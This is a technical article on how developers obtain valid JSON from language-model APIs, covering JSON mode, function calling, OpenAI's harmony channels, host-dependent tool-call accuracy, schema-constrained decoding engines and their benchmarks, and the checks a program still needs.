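If JSON mode works, the reply can't have a preamble, a code fence or a closing remark, because JSON's grammar has no place for them. Chat text can still appear inside a string, though. `{"message": "Sure! The capital of Norway is Oslo."}` is valid JSON, and so are `{"capital": "Oslo"}` and `{}`. JSON mode therefore guarantees valid syntax but not a match to a particular schema. The developer still has to name the fields in the prompt, and OpenAI recommends checking the output with a validation library and retrying if necessary.

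Willison wrote in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) that JSON mode and function calling usually returned valid JSON but didn't guarantee it. In its current guide, OpenAI promises valid JSON "except for in some edge cases", which the developer's program must detect.

### Endless whitespace and unfinished objects

In JSON mode, if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, the model may produce whitespace until it reaches the token limit. LangChain's copy of OpenAI's reference text describes this as a seemingly "stuck" request.

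The JSON grammar suggests why a model in JSON mode can write one line break after another. If the prompt asks for the capital of Norway and doesn't mention JSON, the model's most probable first token might be "The", which JSON mode blocks. An opening brace is legal, but so is a line break, because JSON allows any amount of whitespace before the value. If the model gives the line break a higher probability than the brace, it will probably write the line break, and the same can happen at every token after that.

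To catch this mistake early, OpenAI's API returns an error if the word "JSON" doesn't appear anywhere in the conversation. The check is only for the word, so a prompt that includes an article about JSON would pass even if it didn't tell the model to write JSON.

A model can also start the object and then print technically valid text without ever closing it. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes, described failures in JSON mode as "rarer but more catastrophic" than ordinary ones. The program can wait a minute for the request to hit its limit, and the developer pays for the useless tokens. A sensible limit on output tokens reduces the wait and the charge for both faults.

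But a limit that is too low causes a fault of its own, because it cuts off a good reply before the closing brace. JSON mode controls which token comes next and can't make the model finish in time. OpenAI's sample code checks for this and three other cases before it parses anything:

| What happened | Sign in a Chat Completions response |
|---|---|
| The reply reached the length limit | `finish_reason` is `length` |
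| A content filter stopped the reply | `finish_reason` is `content_filter` |
| The model refused the request | The `refusal` field contains text |
| The model wrote one of the developer's stop sequences | `finish_reason` is `stop`, as for a complete reply |

The last case is easy to miss because the response looks complete, so a developer who switches from prefilled fences to JSON mode should also remove the three-backtick stop sequence.

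### Is JSON mode obsolete?

OpenAI has replaced JSON mode with Structured Outputs, which also enforces a schema (see "Schema-constrained decoding"), but hasn't removed it. The API reference text that LangChain reproduces calls it "the older JSON mode" and doesn't recommend it for GPT-4o and newer models. OpenAI's Java library, in *Class ResponseFormatJsonObject*, also describes JSON mode as an older method. Existing programs don't need an urgent rewrite, because OpenAI's guide still has sample code that uses JSON mode with GPT-5.6.

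Google added JSON mode to its Gemini API in 2024. Developers turned it on by setting the reply's media type to `application/json`, and could add a schema. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running open-weight models, provide APIs modeled on OpenAI's and accept its `json_object` setting.

An API can accept a JSON mode setting without enforcing it. Baseten's *JSON mode* says the company, which hosts open-weight models, normally constrains output to valid JSON. One of its models, Muse Spark Open, accepts `json_object` but can still return text that isn't valid JSON. The Redis bug described earlier involved the same problem.

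A developer can quickly test whether a server enforces JSON mode by turning it on, setting a low token limit, and asking for one plain English sentence about JSON. If the reply is an ordinary sentence, the server isn't enforcing the setting. A JSON object or a run of whitespace suggests that it is.

### How function calling separates data from prose

OpenAI released function calling on June 13, 2023, almost five months before JSON mode, according to *Function calling*, a copy of its documentation. The feature's main purpose is to let a model use other software. If a user asks about the weather, the model can write the name of a weather function and its arguments, and the developer's program runs the function and returns the result. Because the model only writes a function name and arguments, the feature is also useful for getting data into a program.

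The clearest public account of the mechanism comes from OpenAI (2025), in its guide to *harmony*, the text format that its open-weight gpt-oss models learned in training. OpenAI designed harmony to mimic its Responses API, so its hosted models may work in a similar way. A call has five steps:

1. The developer sends a list of functions with the request. Each has a name, a description and a JSON Schema for its arguments.
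2. The server turns this list into text and puts it in the prompt.
3. The model decides whether to call a function. If it does, it writes a header with the function's name, then the arguments as JSON, and then a token that marks the end of the call.
4. The server stops generating at that token and splits the output at the markers.
5. The server returns the function's name and arguments in their own fields, apart from any prose.

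For a function that saves a city, the text in step 2 would look like this:

    // Saves a city and its country.
    type save_city = (_: {
    city: string,
    country: string,
    }) => any;

The markers in steps 3 and 4 are *special tokens*, which have their own numbers in the model's vocabulary. In harmony, token 200012 ends a call. If a user types the same characters into a message, the server can encode them as ordinary tokens with different numbers. This makes special tokens much safer boundaries than braces or backticks, which also appear in normal text.

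The response to the developer's program might then look like this, in shortened form:

    "output": [
      {"type": "message",
       "content": [{"type": "output_text",
                    "text": "Sure! I'll save Oslo for you."}]},
      {"type": "function_call",
       "name": "save_city",
       "arguments": "{\"city\": \"Oslo\", \"country\": \"Norway\"}"}
    ]

The first item is the kind of preamble that breaks a JSON parser. Here it does no harm, because the server keeps it separate from the function call, and the program parses only the `arguments` of the item of type `function_call`.

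The program should find the call by its type, not its position. The output can contain tool calls, reasoning and other items, and OpenAI's *Libraries* documentation warns developers not to assume that the first item holds the text. OpenAI's models have also been able to request more than one call in a single message since November 2023. If the model saves Oslo and Lima in separate calls, a program that reads only the first will lose Lima without an error.

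The `arguments` field is a string. The server builds the outer response and can make sure it parses, but the model writes the JSON inside the string, which the program must parse separately.

### Forcing a call to a function that nobody runs

By default, the model can answer in prose instead of calling a function. In an example from Microsoft's *Use the functions tool*, a program gives a model one function, which returns the time. The model gives a friendly reply to "Hello" but calls the function when asked "What time is it?" This suits an assistant, but a program that extracts data needs a call every time.

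The `tool_choice` setting controls whether the model calls a function. According to Modular's *Function calling* page, which documents a server for open-weight models, `none` forbids calls, `auto` lets the model decide, and `required` demands at least one. OpenAI's API also lets the developer name the function that the model must call. A server can enforce a required call by writing the start of the call itself, which works like a prefill, or by blocking tokens that would begin a prose reply.

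A program can use function calling to get structured data even if the function doesn't exist. Willison's datasette-extract, a tool that turns text into database rows, defined a function only for this purpose. The program stores the arguments the model returns and never runs the function. Before Structured Outputs, this was the usual way to ask OpenAI's models for particular fields, because JSON mode didn't accept a schema.

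The trick is slightly awkward if the conversation has to continue. Sanders pointed out that the developer then has to pretend the call succeeded, for example by returning `{"success": true}`.

Forcing a function call, like prefilling an opening brace, can lead the model to invent a missing value. A field that allows null, or a second function for reporting missing data, lets the model indicate that the value is missing instead.

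OpenAI's *Function calling* guide says that GPT-6 Astra requires the Responses API for tool calls, and OpenAI's *Model guidance* gives the same rule for GPT-6.1 Sol. The older Chat Completions API still accepts requests to Sol without tools. A program that uses function calls through Chat Completions to get data from either of these new models therefore has to move to the Responses API or use another method, such as Structured Outputs.

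### Calls that still fail

The function's schema is in the prompt, so the model knows which arguments to write, but the text of a prompt can't force it to write them. OpenAI makes this point about schemas in harmony prompts, which influence the model without guaranteeing that it will comply. Without strict checking, a call to `save_city` can fail in at least five ways:

| What the program receives | Problem |
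|---|---|
| `{"city": "Oslo", "country": "Nor` | The arguments don't parse |
| `{"city": "Oslo"}` | A required argument is missing |
| `{"city": "Oslo", "country": "Norway", "population": 717000}` | The model invented an argument |
| A call to `store_city` | The request didn't offer this function |
| "The capital of Norway is Oslo." | There is no call |

According to OpenAI's guide, JSON mode is always on during function calling. This should rule out most of the first kind on OpenAI's own service, except in replies that hit the length limit. Other servers may not do this. The next three kinds parse correctly, so a program that checks only for parsing errors will miss them. An invented argument can be harmless if the program ignores unknown fields, but passing it directly to a Python function usually raises an exception.

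A prose answer is the easiest failure to handle, because the program can detect that there is no function call and retry with `tool_choice` set to `required`. A *strict* setting prevents malformed calls by enforcing the schema while the model writes the arguments.

### Preambles that OpenAI trains for

Function calling makes preambles harmless, and OpenAI has since begun to encourage them. They let users follow what an agent is doing, since it may spend minutes calling tools before it has an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* says the company trained GPT-5 to write plans and progress updates in "tool preamble" messages. The guide's example response has three separate items: a summary of the model's reasoning, a message about checking a live weather service, and the function call.

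OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.5 suggests asking for such a message before any tool calls in a longer task, so that users see text sooner. Models wrote these messages before they were called preambles; in the forum thread *Realtime API Preamble Inconsistent*, one participant noted that function-calling models could always write text before a call. Another user in the thread complained that a voice agent skipped its preamble about a third of the time, so a program shouldn't depend on finding one.

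Harmony keeps these messages apart with *channels*, which are labels in the header of each message the model writes:

| Channel | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `analysis` | The model's reasoning, which users shouldn't see |
| `commentary` | Calls to the developer's functions, and preambles |
| `final` | The answer for the user |

A function call and a preamble can both appear in the commentary channel, but only the call has a recipient, such as `functions.save_city`. The server needs both the channel and the recipient to sort the output correctly.

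In *How differentiate preamble from final response during streaming?*, a developer using GPT-5 wanted to show preambles in a different style but couldn't reliably tell them from the final answer as the text arrived. OpenAI's API reference page *Cancel a response* now lists an optional `phase` field for assistant messages, with the values `commentary` and `final_answer`.

The `phase` field also matters to a program that expects JSON in the final answer. If the model searches the web with a tool that OpenAI runs and then writes the JSON as ordinary text, one response can contain both a preamble and the answer. The `output_text` shortcut in OpenAI's software libraries joins all the text in a response into one string, so a parser given that string could find "I'll look that up" before the opening brace. The program can avoid this by reading only the message whose phase is `final_answer`.

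### When the server mixes up the parts

All of this depends on the server sorting the output correctly. As thepushkarp (2026), in *[Bugfix] Fix Harmony preamble visibility in Responses API* explained, vLLM mishandled harmony's commentary channel until February 2026. In the Responses API, it treated preambles as hidden reasoning, so users never saw them. In Chat Completions, it treated everything outside the analysis channel as visible text, including the arguments of function calls. If the model called a search function, the user-facing text would contain `{"query": "weather in SF"}`.

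The repair corrected both faults, but thepushkarp warned that it could break programs that relied on the old behaviour, because it moved preambles from the reasoning field to the content field. A program that parsed the content as JSON may have worked before the update only because the server kept the preamble out of that field. Before the update, vLLM also removed the commentary channel from the prompt when the developer supplied no functions, which prevented the model from writing preambles in those sessions. After the update, the model could write them. A new version of the server can therefore change the format of a reply even if the model stays the same.

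Reasoning text causes a similar problem with many other open-weight models. *ChatML vs Harmony* describes an older format in which the model writes its reasoning between "think" tags and its function calls between other tags, all in one stream of text. The server needs a parser for each part. In SGLang, the operator has to turn these parsers on. SGLang's *Kimi K2.6* instructions list one option for separating the model's reasoning from its answer and another for its tool calls.

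If the reasoning parser is off or is meant for a different model, the program receives several paragraphs of reasoning followed by the JSON. `json.loads` then fails at the first character, with the same "Expecting value" message that a greeting causes. Extracting the JSON is riskier than with a greeting, because a model often drafts its answer while reasoning. If it first writes `{"city": "Bergen", "country": "Norway"}` and then replaces it with a different answer, a program that takes the first valid object will save the discarded draft.

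The best fix is to configure the server properly. If the developer can't do that, the program should delete everything through the closing think tag before looking for JSON. Searching for a matching pair of tags is less reliable because some models' prompts end with the opening tag, so the reply contains only the closing one. If there is no closing tag, the model may have reached its length limit while still reasoning, and any JSON object in the text could be a draft.

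Without a tool-call parser, a function call arrives as ordinary text, with its tags and arguments in the content field, and the field for function calls is empty. The program therefore treats the response as a prose answer.

### The same model on different hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, has measured how much the server matters. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to different companies that host a Kimi model. For each response that contains a tool call, it checks the arguments against the function's schema. The latest results that it lists are from November 15, 2025, for two models, K2-0905 and K2 Thinking. These are the shares of tool-call responses that passed for ten of the services:

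| Service | K2-0905 | K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.77% | 98.96% |
| NovitaAI | 100% | 96.46% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.91% |
| Chutes | 96.70% | 83.05% |
| vLLM | 76.00% | 87.22% |
| SGLang | 73.13% | 95.52% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.44% | 95.74% |
| Together | 71.96% | 84.63% |

vLLM and SGLang are programs that Moonshot AI tested directly, and the others are hosting services. With K2-0905, more than a quarter of Together's tool-call responses were invalid, while Moonshot AI's own service had no errors in 1,274. Each service handled over a thousand such responses, so a gap of this size can't be chance. A good result with one model also says little about the next. DeepInfra was perfect with K2-0905 and failed about 13% of the time with K2 Thinking on the same date.

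If each call has a 76% chance of being valid and failures are independent, all ten of an agent's calls would be valid about 6% of the time.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the causes of some of these failures. An engineer ran K2-0905 on vLLM and got only 218 valid calls from the test, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot AI's service. There were three faults in the software around the model:

- vLLM left out the end of the prompt, which tells the model to begin its own reply. The model often continued the conversation as plain text and made no call.
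- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM turned the empty string into a list, and the prompt then contained the list's Python notation as literal text.
- vLLM expected every call to have an identifier such as `functions.search:2`. If the model wrote `search:2`, the parser crashed and threw away a valid call.

After Moonshot AI and the engineer fixed the prompt faults, the number of valid calls rose from 218 to 1,007, but the share of calls that were valid fell from 88% (of 248) to 76% (of 1,325). Before the repair, most failures didn't count as calls, so they didn't lower the percentage. A developer who tracks only malformed calls could therefore overlook a server that makes almost no calls.

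Moonshot AI's test therefore also compares when each service calls a tool with when the official service does, and combines missed and unnecessary calls into a single score, called F1. With K2-0905, Groq's arguments were always valid, but its F1 was 69.52%, below the 80% that Moonshot AI considers acceptable. The threshold is well below 100% because sampling is random. When Moonshot AI tested its own K2-0905 service repeatedly, the average F1 was 84%. With K2 Thinking, Chutes made calls in 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, nearly twice as many as the official service.

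After the prompt repairs, vLLM's remaining errors included calls to functions that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot AI's service prevents these calls with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks the names of functions that the request doesn't offer. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. Six of the services tested with K2-0905 scored between 72% and 76%, which suggests but doesn't prove that they also lacked one.

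A program that only extracts data would probably see fewer errors than these. Moonshot AI's test uses multi-turn conversations, often with earlier calls, whereas an extraction request may offer one function and have no history for the model to imitate. The figures are also a year old, and both servers have changed since. EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, an independent version of the test, lets developers run half of the original requests against a host of their choice.

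In April 2026, with the release of Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI replaced the test with a broader one. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks, including the tool-call test, image reading and long mathematical answers. Running all six takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. Moonshot AI had traced many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to wrong sampling settings, such as temperature, and now enforces the right ones on its own API. It had also found widespread differences between other companies' APIs and its own. It now gives hosts early access to new models and plans to publish a continuing leaderboard. To address the schema errors, it advises hosts to constrain the output during generation.

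## Schema-constrained decoding

JSON mode blocks any token that would break JSON's grammar, so it rules out fences and greetings but doesn't restrict which fields the model outputs. Schema-constrained decoding uses the same method with a narrower grammar, which the server builds from the developer's schema. OpenAI and Anthropic both call their versions structured outputs. If the model finishes normally, the reply contains only the payload and almost always has the right fields and types. A program still has to check for refusals, cut-off replies and violations of a few rules that the grammar doesn't enforce.

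### How the server chooses each token

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the server picks one. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the server picks:

1. Before the reply starts, the server compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that describes every permitted reply.
2. It finds the position in the grammar that the reply has reached.
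3. It works out which tokens can come next and records them in a *mask*, a list with a 1 for each allowed token and a 0 for each of the others.
4. It multiplies the model's probabilities by the mask, which sets every forbidden token to zero.
5. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
6. It picks a token, adds it to the reply and goes back to step 2, until it picks the token that ends the reply.

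Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, give the masking step as a formula. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t and m(t) is its value in the mask, the new probability is

    p'(t) = m(t) × p(t) / Σ m(u) × p(u)

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. As Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) explain in *XGrammar*, servers usually get the same result by setting the raw scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity before turning the scores into probabilities.

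Suppose a program asks for the Oslo object, and the model has four candidates for its first token. The probabilities are made up:

| First token | Model's probability | Mask | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code fence | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| `Here` | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| `{` | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| `Sure` | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

Without the mask, the model would begin with wrapper text 90% of the time. With the mask, the sum in the formula is 0.10, so the brace's probability becomes 0.10 / 0.10 = 1 and the reply must begin with it. A real vocabulary has a few other legal openings, such as a single token containing both a brace and a quotation mark.

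When several tokens are legal, the mask keeps their relative probabilities. Suppose the schema allows only "Norway" or "Sweden" as the country, and the model gives "Norway" 0.45, "Sweden" 0.15 and "Norge" 0.40. The mask removes "Norge", and the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25.

A prefilled brace would also have fixed the first token, but the mask applies to the whole reply. For a schema that requires a city and then a country, and forbids other fields, these are some of the positions:

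| Reply so far | What can come next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | An opening brace |
| `{` | The field name `"city"` |
| `{"city": "Oslo` | More text, or a quotation mark to end the string |
| `{"city": "Oslo"` | A comma, because the country is missing |
| `{"city": "Oslo", "country": "Norway"` | The closing brace |
| `{"city": "Oslo", "country": "Norway"}` | Whitespace or the end of the reply |

Grammars often allow whitespace between the other parts too. The last row shows why a closing remark can't appear. Without the constraint, the model may be very likely to write "Let me know if you need anything else", but with it, "Let" has a probability of zero after the final brace, and so does a closing fence.

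*Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a position *live* if at least one path leads from it to a complete reply, and allows a token only if it leads to a live position. With this mask, an unfinished reply can always become valid, but the model may run out of tokens before it reaches the final brace.

The grammar also can't ensure that the parsed text is correct. It blocks the invalid escape `\s` in `\sqrt` but allows `\times`, where the parser turns `\t` into a tab.

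### Why nested data can need a stack

The server must track its position in the grammar. The simplest way is to use a *finite-state machine*, which moves between a fixed set of states as it reads each character. Willard and Louf describe one with five parts: the states, the alphabet, the rule for moving between states, a starting state, and the states in which the text may end.

They illustrate it with a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the machine rules out "A". If the model chooses ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" can follow. If it chooses "1", every token except "A" is still allowed.

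A simple implementation would test the whole vocabulary at every step, which for GPT-2 means 50,257 tokens. Willard and Louf run these tests in advance and store the legal tokens for each state in an index. During generation, the server only looks up the current state, which on average takes the same time regardless of vocabulary size. Their method is the basis of Outlines, an open-source Python library.

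A finite-state machine can't handle unlimited nesting. In its 2024 announcement of Structured Outputs, OpenAI gives the example of a web page layout in which each component has a list of child components of the same kind. The schema refers to itself, so the nesting has no maximum depth.

A machine with 100 states that reads 100 opening brackets must be in some state at least twice. If, for example, it is in the same state after three brackets as after five, it treats whatever comes next the same way in both cases. It should accept three closing brackets after three opening ones, but then it also accepts three after five, which leaves two brackets open. Adding states only moves the problem to a greater depth.

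A *context-free grammar* avoids this because its rules can refer to themselves. For example, the rule for a component can define its children as components. The server follows such a grammar using a *pushdown automaton*, a finite-state machine with a stack, which is a list that grows and shrinks at one end and has no fixed maximum size. When the automaton enters a nested component, it records on the stack where to return, and it removes that record when the component ends.

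Many schemas don't need a context-free grammar. The Oslo object has one level, and a finite-state machine can handle a schema with a known maximum depth by using separate states for each level, though the number of states can become very large. OpenAI chose context-free grammars partly because nested and recursive schemas were hard to handle without them.

### Tokens that cross grammar boundaries

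*SGLang* (2023), the paper behind the server of that name, points out that grammars describe characters but models produce tokens, and the two don't correspond one to one. A single token may contain a quotation mark and either a comma or a brace.

Suppose the reply so far is `{"city": "Oslo`. The token `"` is legal because it ends the string, and `",` is legal because it also adds the comma that must come next. The token `"}` is illegal. Its quotation mark is valid, but its brace would end the object before the required country field. The server therefore has to check every character of a token against the grammar before allowing it.

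Willard and Louf give a similar example in Python. A model might produce `def foo(): pass` as the pieces "d", "ef", " ", "f", "oo(", "):", " " and "pass". The piece "oo(" covers two separate parts of Python's grammar, since it finishes the function's name and opens its parameter list.

Tokens can also be smaller than a character. Computers store many letters outside the English alphabet as two or more bytes, and a token may contain only some of those bytes. XGrammar, the open-source engine that Dong and colleagues built, therefore checks bytes instead of characters.

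### How engines keep the cost low

Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and checking each one at every step would slow generation badly. Willard and Louf's index doesn't fully solve this problem for a pushdown automaton, because the automaton's stack can hold infinitely many different sequences of symbols.

XGrammar avoids most of the work by checking most tokens in advance, which is possible because their legality depends only on the top of the stack. The exceptions are tokens that finish one grammar rule and continue into the surrounding one, like `"}` above. With Llama 3.1 and a JSON grammar, Dong and colleagues found only 1,134 of these, and they reduced the number to 120 by working out in advance what can follow each rule. XGrammar also prepares the mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the model.

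Preparing grammars is harder for agents because each request may offer a different set of functions. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) save time in *XGrammar-2* by reusing parts that grammars share and by preparing masks only for positions the reply reaches. They report that it compiles grammars for tool calls more than six times as fast as earlier engines and adds almost nothing to total response time. SGLang and vLLM can both use it.

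XGrammar-2 can apply a grammar to only part of a reply. The model writes ordinary text until it produces a marker that opens a function call. The engine then enforces that function's schema until the call ends. This lets the model write a preamble for the user and still produce arguments that match the schema.

Guidance, another open-source library, uses an engine called llguidance, which works out its constraints during generation and so needs almost no time to compile a schema. When the grammar allows only one continuation, the engine also saves time by *fast-forwarding*, which means adding that text directly instead of having the model generate it token by token. In the Oslo object, if the grammar fixes the spacing, the model has to choose only the two names and where each one ends, and the engine can supply the rest.

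Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, timed several engines with Llama 3.1 8B on one A100 graphics processor. These are median times for schemas that describe function calls:

| Engine | Compiling the schema | Time to first token | Each later token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | None | 0.10 s | 15.40 ms |
| Guidance | 0.00 s | 0.24 s | 6.37 ms |
| llama.cpp | 0.05 s | 0.20 s | 29.98 ms |
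| Outlines | 3.48 s | 3.65 s | 30.33 ms |

Guidance started later than the unconstrained model but took less than half as long per token, so it made up the delay after about 16 tokens. Outlines and llama.cpp took about twice as long per token as the unconstrained model.

XGrammar didn't work with the software used for this test, so Geng and colleagues compared it with Guidance on a slower setup. On a set of easy schemas from GitHub, XGrammar took 65.57 milliseconds per token and Guidance took 42.03. Geng and colleagues give no time for unconstrained decoding on that setup, so the test doesn't show how much of XGrammar's time came from enforcing the schema. All these figures are from early 2025, before XGrammar-2.

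### Perfect scores on limited tests

OpenAI's announcement included a test on complicated schemas. GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot matched the schema less than 40% of the time. GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot, which OpenAI had trained to understand such schemas, reached 93% without constraints and 100% with them. Training therefore accounted for most of the improvement in this comparison, but without constraints about one request in 14 would still fail.

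OpenAI doesn't say how many cases the test had, and a perfect score on 10,000 cases is much stronger evidence of a low failure rate than a perfect score on 50. Setting (1 − p)^n to 5% in the formula for parse-rate tests and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score on n cases.

In *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) gave nine models tasks such as listing the contents of a tree in order, with 30 trials for each model on each of six data structures. They found no schema violations in any of the 1,620 trials. For one model on one data structure, zero failures in 30 trials is consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. For all the trials together, the limit falls to about 0.2%, if the models and tasks share roughly the same rate.

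These results measure more than constrained decoding. He et al. used the providers' own structured outputs for most models, and Ollama or Instructor for the rest. Instructor can check a finished reply and request another, so an invalid first attempt may not be counted as a violation. The schemas were also simple, such as a list of whole numbers.

### How much of JSON Schema the engines support

JSON Schema has dozens of keywords, and an engine may support only some of them. *JSONSchemaBench* tests engines' support with 9,558 real schemas from sources such as GitHub, Kubernetes and the *Washington Post*. Geng and colleagues recorded how many schemas each engine accepted and what share of those led to a valid reply, which they call the *compliance rate*. An engine with a low compliance rate accepts schemas that it can't reliably enforce.

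The table shows results for schemas that describe function calls and for medium-sized schemas from GitHub:

| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid | GitHub: accepted | GitHub: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% | 90% | 100% | 38% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 77% | 57% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 79% | 52% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 72% | 29% |
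| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | Under 1% | Not reported |

The open-source engines all ran with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, while OpenAI and Google used their own models. This makes the validity rates hard to compare, but the acceptance rates show a clear difference in approach. OpenAI and Google rejected most of the GitHub schemas, and OpenAI's replies were nearly always valid for those it accepted. The open-source engines accepted far more schemas and failed more often. A rejection is easier for a developer to deal with because it usually appears in the first test, while an engine that accepts a schema but ignores part of it may cause an error months later.

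An engine can fail to enforce a schema for several reasons. Outlines often exceeded the test's 40-second limits, especially on schemas with minimum or maximum list lengths. XGrammar tended to be too permissive. In a separate test of 45 groups of JSON Schema features, it allowed at least one invalid value in 38 groups, compared with one group for Guidance. Guidance rejected schemas more often and had compilation errors in 25 groups, compared with 3 for XGrammar.

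Guidance performed best overall, but its developers published the benchmark, and several of the researchers work at Microsoft, where Guidance began. The schemas and code are public, so others can check the results. The engines have changed since January 2025, so a developer choosing one now should test it on the program's own schemas.

### Tests from 2026

More recent tests support the basic claim for small models. In *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested models that turn customers' requests into orders, a schema constraint raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of valid replies from 68.7% to 100%. Gemma 2 2B also reached 100% with the constraint, but only 2% of its orders were correct.

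*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) collects web-scraping requests with schemas that real users wrote, which makes it a harder test of what providers accept. Its developers sent 2,761 of the requests to GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the schema in the API's format setting. When a provider rejected a request, they retried it in plain JSON mode.

Claude's replies matched the schema in 99.9% of the 1,056 requests that Anthropic's structured outputs accepted. Another 245 requests failed because of the schema itself:

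| Reason for rejection | Requests |
|---|---|
| Schema too large or too slow to compile | 132 |
| Unsupported rule about extra fields | 89 |
| Other unsupported keywords | 14 |
| Faulty schema | 10 |

The rejection rate was 18.8%, excluding requests that never got a verdict. It rose from 4.5% for the simplest schemas to 91% for the most complex.

The remaining 1,459 requests hit a limit of 20 grammar compilations per minute. An earlier report of the same run counted these as schema rejections, giving a rejection rate of 62%. The limit is easy to miss in a small test, but it matters for any program that creates a new schema for each request.

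GPT-5.6 matched the schema in 98.8% of cases, and only two requests failed because of an invalid schema. However, the test ran with OpenAI's `strict` option set to false, and OpenAI promises a match only when it is true. The 1.2% failure rate therefore applies to schemas supplied without strict enforcement. For the most complex schemas, the failure rate was 15.6%.

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, found a smaller benefit. They asked three models to extract data from 115 meeting transcripts, first with the schema only in the prompt and then with the provider enforcing it too:

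| Model | Valid with prompt only | Valid with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% |

Singh and colleagues don't explain why enforcement left so many invalid replies. Their limit of 2,048 output tokens is a likely cause. GPT-5.4's drop amounts to about seven transcripts, so some of it may be due to chance.

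The drop from 51% to 37% in *ExtractBench* also came partly from schemas that the providers wouldn't accept. With the schema in the prompt, 26 of 42 attempts to extract data from résumés gave valid JSON. With structured outputs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all rejected the résumé schema, so the number fell to zero. No model produced a valid reply for company financial reports with either method. The schema for those reports has 369 fields, and a complete answer takes about 24,000 tokens.

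### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two versions of the feature. One enforces a schema on the model's final answer, and the other, *strict* function calling, enforces it on the arguments of a function. The table compares OpenAI's terms at launch with Anthropic's 2026 documentation:

| | OpenAI, at launch | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | August 6, 2024 | Beta version dated November 13, 2025; now generally available |
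| Schema for the answer | `response_format` | `output_config.format` |
| Strict function calling | `strict: true` | `strict: true`, for up to 20 functions per request |
| Recursive schemas | Accepted | Rejected |
| Delay for a new schema | Usually under 10 seconds, up to a minute | Varies; the server gives up after 180 seconds |
| Doesn't work with | Several function calls at once | Citations and prefilled replies |

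The delay comes from compiling the grammar. Both companies keep the compiled version, so later requests are faster. Anthropic deletes it 24 hours after its last use. Changing the schema's structure or the set of functions in the request requires a new compilation, but changing a field's description doesn't.

Anthropic allows at most 24 optional fields and 16 fields with more than one possible type across all the strict schemas in a request. Optional fields add complexity quickly because each can be present or absent, so ten of them give 1,024 possible combinations. A developer can often make a field required and let it be null instead, as OpenAI's example for meeting notes does with due dates. With Anthropic, though, a field that can be text or null counts towards the limit of 16.

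Whether Claude's structured outputs are available also depends on the host. Anthropic lists them for five models from the 4.5 and 4.6 generations on an older version of Amazon Bedrock, but not for the newer version. A developer who moves to the newer version needs another way to enforce the format.

Google has let developers add a schema to Gemini's JSON mode since 2024. *ExtractBench* quotes Google's warning that the API "may reject very large or deeply nested schemas". Gemini accepted only 8% of the easy GitHub schemas in a test by Geng and colleagues almost two years ago, but all three companies have released many models since.

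Software between the program and the provider can also turn enforcement off without the developer noticing. According to *ClaimDB* (2026), some leading agent frameworks imitate structured outputs by telling the model to call a particular function for its final answer, even when the server could enforce the schema. A quick test is to ask which country Oslo is in, with a schema that allows only "Peru". If the reply is "Norway", nothing is enforcing the schema. A reply of "Peru" is weaker evidence that something is, because the model may have followed the schema without being constrained to.

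### Checks that a program still needs

OpenAI and Anthropic both let a model's refusal override the schema. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic sets the stop reason to `refusal` but returns HTTP status 200, which normally means success, so a program that checks only the status code will try to parse the refusal as data.

Anthropic warns that a schema field asking for Claude's step-by-step reasoning may lead to a refusal, and suggests asking for a short explanation instead. OpenAI's announcement, by contrast, recommended a field for the model's reasoning steps.

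The grammar leaves out some of a schema's rules. Anthropic's structured outputs don't support minimum and maximum values for numbers, limits on text length, or most limits on list length. A schema that includes these rules normally causes an error, but Anthropic's software libraries can rewrite some schemas so that the API accepts them. In Verma's test, structured outputs would therefore have blocked Claude Haiku 4.5's code fences but not its overlong text.

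Anthropic also doesn't guarantee that fixed values will match the schema's capitalization. If the schema allows "Conversation topic 3", Claude may return "Conversation Topic 3", with no error or unusual stop reason.

A careful program therefore makes these checks in order:

1. If the API returns an error, find out whether the cause is the schema or a rate limit. A retry can help only with the rate limit.
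2. Read the stop reason, and don't parse a refusal or a reply that reached the length limit.
3. Parse the JSON.
4. Match fixed values without regard to capital letters, and replace them with the spelling in the schema.
5. Validate the result against the original schema, including any rules that the API or a library left out.
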